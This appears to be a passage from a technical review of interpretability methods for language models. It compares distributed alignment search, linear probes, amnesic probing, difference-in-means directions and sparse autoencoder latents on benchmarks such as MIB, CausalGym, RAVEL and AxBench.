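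Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measure effects as changes in the log odds of the counterfactual answer over the base answer. They prove that if a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping the parts add up, to first order, to the effect of swapping the whole:

$$e_{\text{part}} + e_{\text{rest}} \approx e_{\text{whole}}$$

Swapping part of an activation can have a larger effect than swapping all of it only if swapping the rest pushes the output back towards the base answer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B on a film-review task, for example, swapping a DAS direction just before the output had 3.0 times the effect of the full swap, so swapping everything else must have about −2 times the full swap's effect. This can happen even if the direction doesn't represent sentiment more purely than the full activation does.

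DAS can have a larger effect than changing the whole input, largely because its cross-entropy loss keeps rewarding it for making the counterfactual answer more probable. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced this loss with a squared error that targets the effect of changing the whole input. Across fourteen models, this brought the DAS effect just before the output close to that target. They attribute DAS's lead over swapping the full activation in CausalGym, the grammar benchmark, to this excess effect rather than to DAS finding a better place to intervene.

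IIA hides much of the problem because it only measures whether the answer changes as predicted. Once the full swap produces the right answer, a stronger push in the same direction doesn't raise the score. MIB also includes pairs on which a strong push towards the counterfactual prompt's answer is wrong. The DAS lead in the MIB table is therefore better evidence of isolation than a lead in log odds would be, although a loss that favors large effects may still help on pairs where the full swap narrowly fails to produce the right answer.

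### The carry in addition

No method scores well on the carry. In Gemma-2, the methods in the MIB table average 29% to 33% over layers and reach at most 44% at their best layer, compared with a floor of about 25%. Muratore and Mathis's method averages 38% and reaches 46% at its best layer. DAS does better in Llama-3.1, averaging 54% and reaching 65% at its best layer. The carry scores differ between versions of the MIB paper. The ones here come from the latest version, which Muratore and Mathis could reproduce from the released code. They noted in November 2026 that the public leaderboard had no addition entry.

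One explanation is that neither model computes a carry. Muratore and Mathis cite earlier findings that transformers trained on addition do compute one explicitly, but a general language model may add differently. For 17+25, it could estimate that the sum is around 40 and separately work out that it ends in 2. This would fit the finding that an apparent carry feature in Llama-3.1 was probably the tens digit of the answer. Such a feature would pass every pair that flips the carry while keeping the base input's tens digits. These pairs make up half the test. It would fail about nine in ten of the random pairs, so it would score about 55% overall. The DAS average of 54% therefore isn't evidence that DAS has partly found the carry. However, its best layer scores 65%, which is higher than a pure tens-digit feature would score.

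Alternatively, the model may have a carry but not store it in a linear subspace, in which case DAS and the masks over neurons and principal components would all miss it. There is little evidence on this. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives an addition score for only the simpler of the two non-linear extensions. That extension averaged 53% in Llama-3.1 and reached 65% at its best layer, no better than ordinary DAS.

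The way a model splits numbers into tokens may also keep a test from detecting a carry that the model represents. Gemma-2 needs three tokens for an answer, and MIB requires the whole number to be right. Muratore and Mathis scored the same subspace at layer 19 in two ways. It got 46.3% under MIB's rule and 71.3% when they only checked which of two sums the model preferred, the one with the carry or the one without. The swap often moved the model's preference in the right direction, but the model then wrote some third number. The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. At layer 20, one version of their training objective won by 45.9% to 45.3% under MIB's rule and lost by 68.9% to 73.1% under the other.

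The 71.3% is a modest result, because guessing between two sums would be right half the time. Tokenization can't explain the low scores in Llama-3.1, which has a single token for every number up to 999. Its scores are most likely low because the tested tokens hold something related to the carry, such as the tens digit, rather than the carry itself. The scoring rule explains part of Gemma-2's low scores, and the rest is unexplained.

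### What a middling score averages over

A score well above the floor and well below 100% could mean that a method has found only an approximation of the variable, or that it works perfectly in some cases and fails in others.

Some of these scores are averaged over layers. For example, DAS averages 77% on MCQA position in Gemma-2 but reaches 93% at its best layer. A method that scored 93% in three quarters of the layers and the floor of 33% in the rest would average 78%.

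Within a single layer, the score averages over inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to find the inputs on which a feature works:

1. Take a set of inputs that the model answers correctly, and swap the feature between every two of them, in both directions.
2. Connect two inputs if both swaps give the output that the high-level causal model predicts.
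3. Search for large groups in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, to check that the groups are not an accident of the sample.

They first tried it on a task with a known answer. They trained GPT-2 small to compute the truth value of "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple facts about the prompt, each true half the time. DAS found a feature for the output at an early position, with an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, one where "A and B" is false, so the answer depends only on C, and one where "A and B" is true. These groups showed that the feature was tracking C.

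An IIA of 0.78 is about what a feature for C alone should get. Copying C from the counterfactual input gives the wrong output only when C is false there and "A and B" differs between the two inputs. These conditions have probabilities 1/2 and 3/8, so 3/16 of the swaps should fail, giving an IIA of 0.81. Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the high-level causal model as a separate variable. Repeating the procedure on this variable separated A from B and recovered the whole formula.

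The same procedure gave a clear pattern on a more natural task, in which Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's place in the list. Swapping the full activation at layer 15 worked well when the question concerned one of the first three statements or the last one, and poorly for those in the middle. Averaging over all ten places would have hidden this difference. Overall, only 24% of input pairs were consistent with the hypothesis, but a classifier using SAE latents picked out inputs on which it had an IIA of 98%.

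Li and colleagues also trained MDAS to isolate a city's language in Llama-3.1 8B. The subspace's IIA was only 14.3% on held-out data, but about 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. They take this to mean that MDAS keeps a few coarse language clusters and loses the finer distinctions. The 98% is weak evidence even for the coarse clusters, because swapping the language between two cities that share it should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also score well. The 14.3% may be little more than the share of city pairs that have a language in common.

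Separate scores for pairs that should change and pairs that should not would settle the question. A method that learns nothing can score perfectly on a test set made up mostly of pairs that should stay the same. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on a different localization method, therefore tests each feature on the two kinds of pair separately, although its headline accuracies average them. RAVEL's Cause and Iso scores make a similar separation, while MIB combines both kinds into one number.

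## Is information that can be read from a model also used by it?

Huang and colleagues trained RAVEL's adversarial probe on the correct label for every activation, but it scored about the same as a swap with no effect. A probe can predict labels well and still perform poorly when used for swaps. It may have memorized the labels, or the activations may contain information that the model doesn't use. Even if the model uses the information, the direction that best predicts the label may not be the one that changes the model's answer.

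### Control tasks

A classifier with enough capacity can learn almost any labelling of a set of activations, so a probe's accuracy partly reflects the probe's own ability to learn. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this effect. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, where each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to memorize them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

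| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe is 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real grammar task and more than 21 points better at memorizing. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that probes can identify the word itself more easily there.

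The method assumes that only the probe can learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because its own type of probe reached 74% on random tags, even though other tests suggested that it was the most selective. Activations that identify the word contain most of what a probe needs to look up an arbitrary tag.

Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning help the model when patched into a direct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed it.

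Control tasks correct for what a probe can learn without the property of interest. They do not test whether the model uses that property.

### Information that a model encodes and ignores

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense therefore carried no information about the answer. A probe could still tell past from present on new sentences with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

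Most of this information came from the networks' starting word vectors. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 61%, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training. In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used the task of deciding whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted an irrelevant letter into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect that letter with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller representations kept less of the irrelevant information.

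A more direct test is to remove a property and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this in BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, projected out the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could beat guessing. Then they let BERT continue and measured how often it predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Without any removal, BERT was right 94% of the time. (It could see the word it was predicting.)

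| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe can easily detect the start of a phrase in BERT's representations, but removing that information does no harm when BERT can see the word it is predicting. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy at predicting the word by about one point. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to measure a correlation well.

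The removal method was crude. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and needed 765 projections to remove information about fine-grained part-of-speech tags from activations with 768 dimensions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 14.6%, but 765 random projections lowered it to 4.9%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT uses the tags. The researchers then removed only the differences between class means, which took 45 projections. Accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after 45 random projections. BERT does rely on part of speech, but much less than the original result suggested.

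Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the phrase-boundary test. Their criticism applies less to that result, because removing too much information would have caused damage and there was none. However, the test covers only linearly encoded information, so BERT could still use phrase boundaries that it encodes in another form.

### Why the best predictor can be the wrong direction to swap

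A probe is trained without the model's later layers, so it puts weight on anything that helps predict the label, including features that merely correlate with the variable. For example, if most Spanish-speaking cities in a sample are in the Americas, a probe for continent can gain accuracy by putting some weight on the language direction, even if the model doesn't use language when asked for the continent.

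A probe can also tilt its weights to cancel noise, as in the case from *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose a variable y is 1 or −1, an unrelated quantity d is 0.6 or −0.6, and all four combinations are equally common. Two neurons compute

h₁ = y + d  and  h₂ = d.

The second neuron, h₂, contains no information about y on its own. But h₁ − h₂ equals y exactly, so a probe fitted with little or no penalty gets weights proportional to (1, −1). The difference in class means is (2, 0).

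Suppose the rest of the model uses only h₁ and answers "yes" when h₁ is positive. The base input has y = 1 and d = 0.6, so its activation is (1.6, 0.6). The counterfactual input has y = −1 and d = 0.6, so its activation is (−0.4, 0.6). Swapping along the probe's direction produces (0.6, 1.6). The probe now reads −1, or "no", but h₁ is still positive, so the model still answers "yes". Swapping along the difference in means produces (−0.4, 0.6), and the model answers "no".

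There are 16 pairs of base and counterfactual inputs. The table shows how many swaps give the right answer, for this model and for a second one that subtracts d itself.

| Direction | Model uses h₁ | Model uses h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, (1, 0) | 16 | 12 |
| Probe, (1, −1) | 12 | 16 |

The probe's direction is the right one if the model cancels the noise in the same way, but the probe's accuracy is perfect whether or not the model does this.

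Statisticians call the probe's weights a filter, and they use "pattern" for the direction in which the activations move when the variable changes. In the proof by Ravfogel and colleagues, the filter is the best predictor and the pattern is the direction to remove. In the example, multiplying the filter, (1, −1), by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the pattern, (1, 0).

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how much this matters in current models. They used a family of directions that runs from one to the other:

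$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Δμ is the difference in means and Σ_W is the covariance of the activations within each class. When λ is small, the direction corrects for noise, as a probe does. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker measured how well each direction detects truthfulness or positive sentiment, and how much adding it to the activations shifts the model's behavior. They scaled each direction so that adding it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

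In Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B, the best direction for steering a concept was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detecting it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact optimum for steering is less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference in means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used matched texts. These experiments add a direction rather than swap a value, so they support the general point but don't measure interchange interventions.

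*Decodability is Not Causality* found a similar split among autoencoder latents, using a probe that detects whether Gemma-2 9B will call a statement true or false. It ranked the latents by how closely they align with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents. Removing 16 latents from both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 latents that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. Removing the probe-only latents shifted the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared ones. When the latents were ranked on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap in flipped answers narrowed to 12.2% for the shared latents against 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

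### CausalGym

Arora and colleagues compared how much the directions found by probes and by other methods change a model's behavior. They built their benchmark, CausalGym, from SyntaxGym, an earlier collection of grammar tests for language models. CausalGym's 29 tasks cover agreement, words that require a negative context, sentences that mislead the reader about their structure, subordinate clauses, and dependencies between distant words. Each task has pairs of prompts that differ in one grammatical feature and call for different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are".

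The models are the Pythia series, which share their training data and its order. CausalGym's main comparison uses nine of them, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and their average accuracy on the tasks rises from 62% to 89% with size. Every method has to find a single direction from 400 examples, and Arora and colleagues swap the activation's value along it. The effect of a swap is

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_c)}\cdot\frac{p'(y_c)}{p'(y_b)}\right)$$

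where y_b and y_c are the correct next words for the base and counterfactual prompts, p is the model's probability before the swap and p′ its probability after it. If the model gives "is" 0.8 and "are" 0.1 before the swap, and 0.2 and 0.4 after it, the effect is log(8 × 2), or 2.8. An effect of 0 means that the swap changed nothing. For each layer, Arora and colleagues take the part of the sentence where the method works best, and then they average over layers.

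Distributed alignment search (DAS) might do well only because it trains on the model's outputs. CausalGym checks for this with a control task that replaces the correct next words with arbitrary ones. In the agreement example, "dog" replaces "is" and "give" replaces "are". The model has no reason to connect these words with grammar, so a large effect on this task shows that a method can force the model to produce them. CausalGym subtracts the effect on the control task from the effect on the real task.

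The table gives average effects, with the value after subtracting the control in parentheses.

| Pythia model | DAS | Probe | Difference in means | First principal component | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 (1.84) | 1.16 (1.38) | 1.04 (1.24) | 0.48 (0.54) | 1.40 (1.58) |
| 70M | 7.60 (2.87) | 2.70 (2.86) | 2.12 (2.15) | 1.16 (1.05) | 2.81 (2.77) |
| 160M | 7.93 (2.93) | 3.13 (3.27) | 2.23 (2.34) | 1.26 (1.24) | 3.17 (3.36) |
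| 1B | 10.74 (3.34) | 3.66 (4.24) | 3.17 (3.09) | 2.07 (1.78) | 4.23 (4.29) |
| 6.9B | 9.95 (2.48) | 3.42 (3.79) | 2.91 (2.85) | 1.81 (1.50) | 4.20 (4.36) |

Before the control effect is subtracted, DAS has two to four times the effect of the probe at every model size. Subtracting it leaves about a sixth of that lead in the smallest model and almost none at 31M and 70M parameters, and the probe is ahead from 160M up. DAS also falls behind the difference in means from 1.4B up, but stays ahead of the principal component at every size. The probe's score rises after the subtraction because some swaps along its direction push the two arbitrary words the wrong way, making the control effect negative.

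On individual tasks, DAS can go far beyond what the model does by itself. In one task, the 14M model chooses correctly between "ever" and "never" 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Swapping the full activation has an effect of 0.10 on this task, while DAS has an effect of 5.50. In the 6.9B model, DAS has an effect of 14.0 on the same task, of which 0.7 remains after the control. Arora and colleagues also found DAS effects in a 1B model at the start of training, before it had learned anything.

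The subtraction does not estimate how much of a DAS direction is genuine, because DAS trains again for the control and can choose a different direction. The probe and the difference in means keep essentially the same direction, since they depend only on how the prompts are grouped, which the control leaves unchanged. The control therefore shows that a large effect on the next word is weak evidence that DAS has found the variable, but it does not show that the direction DAS found for the real task is wrong.

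CausalGym also offers evidence on how fitting a probe affects its direction. In the 70M model, a probe without a penalty had an effect of 1.72, and one with a strong penalty on squared weights had an effect of 2.70. A strong penalty moves the weights towards the difference in means, but the difference in means had an effect of only 2.12. An intermediate direction was therefore best, as for sentiment in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment. Arora and colleagues chose the penalty by its effect on the model's output, so fitting the probe used a little counterfactual information.

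Linear discriminant analysis, which divides the difference in means by the within-class covariance, hardly beat a random direction (0.27 against 0.01 in the 6.9B model). This is probably because dividing by the covariance favors directions along which the activations barely vary, so a swap along them hardly changes the activations.

### Matching latents to human annotations

A similar gap can appear when researchers label the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by checking which ones are active when a concept is present. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of matching with a stricter test. The study used SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents, trained on the outputs of the image models CLIP and DINOv2 rather than on language models.

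For each attribute that people had annotated, such as a bird's spotted breast, researchers searched for up to three autoencoder latents whose on/off pattern best agreed with the annotations. They then used an image generator to edit photographs so that only one attribute changed. The perturbation score rises when the matched latents switch on as the attribute appears and off as it disappears. Both this score and the agreement score were much lower for untrained autoencoders, while three existing measures did not consistently show this drop.

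On bird photographs, the matching and perturbation scores moved together for two of the four SAE designs. For top-k autoencoders, the matching score improved up to 2,048 latents, but the perturbation score peaked early and then dropped sharply. On photographs of everyday scenes, the scores diverged in a similar way for most designs at large sizes. Across all the autoencoders, the correlation between the scores on these photographs was near zero when Klotz and colleagues matched groups of latents and negative when they matched single ones. A latent can agree with the annotations because it responds to something that usually appears with the object, such as its typical background. Editing out only the object reveals this.

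These edits change the image without directly intervening on the model's activations. They test whether a latent responds to the attribute itself rather than to something correlated with it, but not whether the model uses the latent.

### What a probe result supports

If a probe is accurate on new inputs and beats a suitable control, the information is recoverable from the activations, at least for inputs like those tested. That can help a researcher decide where to intervene. In CausalGym, probes and DAS largely agreed on which parts of the sentence mattered most in each layer, even though the two methods' effects differed greatly in size.

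Elazar and colleagues argue that if a probe for some information does no better than chance, the model cannot be using that information at the point probed. This holds only if the probe could have detected every form in which the model might encode the information. A linear probe, for example, could miss a non-linear encoding.

Probes remain the right tool when the goal is prediction, as in monitoring a model for false answers or harmful requests. A monitor doesn't need a direction that the model uses, and requiring one can lower its accuracy. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with large effects on later layers. Steering improved substantially, but median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, raising the error rate by about half. A monitor does need its correlations to hold in deployment, so accuracy on the training distribution is not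 enough to show that it will be reliable.

Being able to predict a model's errors may not provide a way to fix them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied probes that predict whether an answer will be correct before the model gives it. Steering the model along directions chosen in seven ways, including the probe's weights and the difference in means, did not consistently raise the success rate, though the tests were small.

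Sadeghi and Becker combined probing with steering. Steering a model towards "I don't know" along the difference in means made it decline 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where its wrong answers were inconsistent, but only 2 to 5 points more often where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. It also made the model decline some questions it would have answered correctly, so they steered only when a probe flagged the question. This protected correct answers, but only Qwen passed their full test, which also required keeping at least 80% of the increase in declined questions where the wrong answers were inconsistent.

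## How well do sparse autoencoder features work when the variable is known?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn without labels, so they may have no latents that match a particular variable, such as a city's country. When an SAE does badly on a known variable, its dictionary may lack latents that represent only that variable, or the researcher may have picked the wrong latents. On the MIB benchmark, SAE latents did no better than neurons, even when a trained mask selected the latents. Studies that focus on SAEs give more evidence about which explanation is right.

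### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger tested whether four public SAEs for GPT-2 small have latents that carry a city's country separately from its continent. Because GPT-2 small is a weak model, they made the task easier by putting five solved examples in each prompt and dropping cities whose country or continent the model got wrong, along with cities whose names take more than one token. That left 40 cities, which make 1,600 pairs for each target. They trained on 70% of the pairs and tested on 20%, so the test pairs are new combinations of cities that also appear in training.

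For each SAE, one mask was trained to change the country and keep the continent, and another to do the reverse. A mask over neurons was the baseline, and distributed alignment search (DAS) was the upper reference point. The four SAEs are a standard one from Joseph Bloom, OpenAI's top-k SAE, and two from Apollo Research trained with an output penalty, one of which was also penalized for changing later layers' activations. The table gives Disentangle scores in percent, with the country target first and the continent target second. The "facts kept" columns give how often the model still answers country and continent prompts correctly when the reconstruction replaces the activation and nothing is swapped.

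| Feature space | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 | Facts kept, layer 1 | Facts kept, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 / 96 | 94 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Neurons | 71 / 72 | 73 / 72 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 / 73 | 70 / 70 | 95 / 95 | 88 / 90 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 / 45 | 64 / 62 | 56 / 47 | 77 / 86 |
| Apollo SAE, output penalty | 54 / 52 | 44 / 40 | 67 / 35 | 84 / 76 |
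| Apollo SAE, output and later layers | 59 / 57 | 44 / 39 | 1 / 0 | 83 / 61 |

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that SAEs struggle to match neurons and that none comes close to DAS. Their results strongly support the conclusion about DAS for the SAEs they tested. The comparison with neurons needs more scrutiny, because the neuron baseline is probably no better than a trivial swap.

Swapping every neuron for the country target and swapping none for the continent target both score (1 + s)/2, where s is the share of city pairs with the same continent. The original RAVEL has the same kind of floor. The neuron masks at layer 1 behave much like these trivial interventions. The country mask swapped 89% of the neurons and got the country right 96% of the time but the continent only 46%. The continent mask swapped 12% and got the country right 97% of the time and the continent 48%. If s is about 47%,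 the trivial score is 73% or 74%, and the neuron masks scored 71% to 73%. The paper plots the score of an empty intervention as a dotted line without printing the number, so this value of s is an estimate from the masks' results.

The number of neurons swapped isn't enough to prove the point, since DAS also swapped 76% of its coordinates for country and 21% for continent. But at layer 1, DAS kept the continent correct 93% of the time while changing the country.

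The OpenAI SAE shows the same pattern as the neurons, with 95% on country and 51% on continent when country was the target, so their tie means neither mask usefully separated the two attributes. The other SAEs scored below the trivial level, which is possible because Chaudhary and Geiger left out the reconstruction error, so even a mask that selects nothing sends the damaged reconstruction into the model. That explains much of the Bloom SAE's result at layer 1, where reconstruction alone made the model lose about half of its facts. It doesn't fully explain the Apollo SAEs' results at layer 5, where the model kept 61% to 84% of the facts before any swap but got the continent right only 18% to 22% of the time afterwards.

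The skyline may be too high as well. An activation in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, so a subspace could easily overfit to 40 particular cities. Multi-task DAS scored about 74 for country and 81 for continent on unseen cities in Llama2-7B.

### Newer dictionaries and different training

Results on Gemma-2 2B are better. The public SAE that Chanin repeatedly scored reached 0.706 on SAEBench's version of RAVEL, compared with 0.87 for the supervised skyline. Vafaii and colleagues trained their own baseline SAEs with five random seeds, and one configuration averaged 0.717, with a standard deviation of 0.009.

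Karvonen and colleagues compared SAE designs and found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL, although they were slightly worse than the others at reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation on its own. Their lead in separating concepts grew with dictionary size.

The training objective matters too. End-to-end training, the approach behind the Apollo SAEs, takes a lot of compute because every step runs the language model forwards twice and backwards once. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added the output penalty only for a short final stage of 25 million tokens. This reduced the extra prediction loss from reconstruction by 20% to 50%, about as much as full end-to-end training does.

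When Karvonen fine-tuned SAEBench's dictionaries this way, RAVEL scores rose substantially for standard ReLU SAEs and fell for top-k SAEs. ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because they reconstruct less accurately and their sparsity penalty pushes active latents towards zero. SAEs trained end-to-end from the start scored notably lower on RAVEL than ordinary SAEs, although both disturbed the model's predictions by similarly small amounts. Dictionaries that preserve the model's output equally well can therefore differ in how cleanly they separate a city's attributes.

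Karvonen offers two possible reasons for the low scores. End-to-end training can't shuffle activations from different texts, which may hurt performance. Alternatively, the features may be closer to what the model computes but too entangled to score well on current metrics. The second reason is less convincing for RAVEL than for metrics based on human labels, because RAVEL scores the model's own answers and the supervised skyline shows that a cleaner separation exists.

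### AxBench

Steering also tests causal effect, but it adds a direction to the activations instead of swapping a value. A steering score shows whether a feature can influence the model in the way its label suggests, but it provides little evidence about whether the feature isolates a variable.

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other methods on this test at two layers each of instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B. They sampled 500 concepts for each layer from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts automatically generated descriptions of the latents in the public GemmaScope SAEs, so each concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it. For the supervised methods, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses containing each concept, and 72 of Gemma's ordinary responses to other instructions served as negative examples.

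AxBench has two scores. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Some of the passages without the concept use a related word in a different sense. For steering, each method adds its direction while the model follows instructions, and a language model rates the responses from 0 to 2 on whether they contain the concept, address the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that ignores the instruction gets 0 however often it mentions the concept. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on five instructions and tested it on five others.

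| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning of the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
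| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The SAE ranked seventh of twelve methods on steering and ninth of twelve on detection. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection. Difference in means beat the SAE on about 60% of the concepts. But the SAE steered better than the linear probe, which was nearly the best detector.

For the second SAE row, Wu and colleagues chose the latent whose activity best distinguished each concept's positive training examples from its negative ones. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often had a latent that responded to the concept, but selecting by automatic label had missed it. Steering didn't improve. A latent that is active when a concept is present may do little to make the model write about that concept.

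Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE did poorly partly because of its labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

### Lenses against latents

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar verdict in a smaller benchmark that also included the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens multiplies an activation by the model's output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tuned lens first applies a learned linear transformation. The paper made both lenses usable for steering by raising the score of a token such as "coffee" and mapping the scores back to an activation with an approximate inverse. The benchmark covered ten simple topics on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama3-8B, using 210 open-ended prompts, and counted steering as successful when the topic word appeared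 in the output.

For edits of the same size, the lenses generally succeeded most often, though ReFT-r1 was competitive on Gemma-2 2B. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits. The lenses succeeded around 50% to 60% of the time while coherence stayed near its normal level. Prompting did better than all of these methods. The probes steered poorly even though they had classified every test example correctly.

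The scoring suits the lenses because they act directly on the score of the word that counts as a success. But they can't express every concept. For example, the logit lens had no token for French, one of the targets Bhalla and colleagues tested. For SAEs, Bhalla and colleagues again identify the labels as the problem. A latent described as "references to coffee" sometimes encoded beans, so it raised mentions of coffee only some of the time.

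### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers have been picking the wrong kind of latent. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words in the prompt, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. A label based on the texts that activate a latent describes what the latent responds to, but may give no information about its effect on the output.

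To tell the two apart, they multiply a latent's decoder direction by the output matrix and take the 20 tokens it promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the latent up strongly, and find the listed token that now ranks highest. If p is that token's probability, r its rank and |V| the size of the vocabulary, then

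$$P = \Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{after}} - P_{\mathrm{before}}$$

Because the vocabulary is so large, the term in brackets is close to 1 for any token the model might plausibly produce, and the score is nearly the token's probability. The calculation needs no data about the concept.

In a sample of 100 latents per layer of Gemma-2 2B, high input scores were typical of the first half of the model and high output scores of the last third, and few latents scored high on both. For example, a latent in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score near zero. Turning it up moderately had no visible effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the input. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair", and turning it up produced a fluent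 sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2 9B, keeping only latents with a high enough output score.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, no filter | 0.191 | 0.140 | Wu and colleagues |
| SAE, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 | Arad and colleagues |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 | Arad and colleagues |
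| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 | Wu and colleagues |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 | Wu and colleagues |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 | Wu and colleagues |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores in AxBench, but part of that gain came before any filtering. They used a different sample of instructions and a different language model as judge, and their unfiltered SAE already scored 1.5 times as high as AxBench's at layer 20 and 2.8 times as high at layer 31. Filtering raised their own score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They didn't rerun the supervised methods, which might also have scored higher under the new judge.

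The filter also removes concepts from the average, because each AxBench concept comes with only one latent. Arad and colleagues do not report how many concepts remain. In their sample across all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents. The filter helps predict which latents will steer well, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs a particular concept whose latent fails the test.

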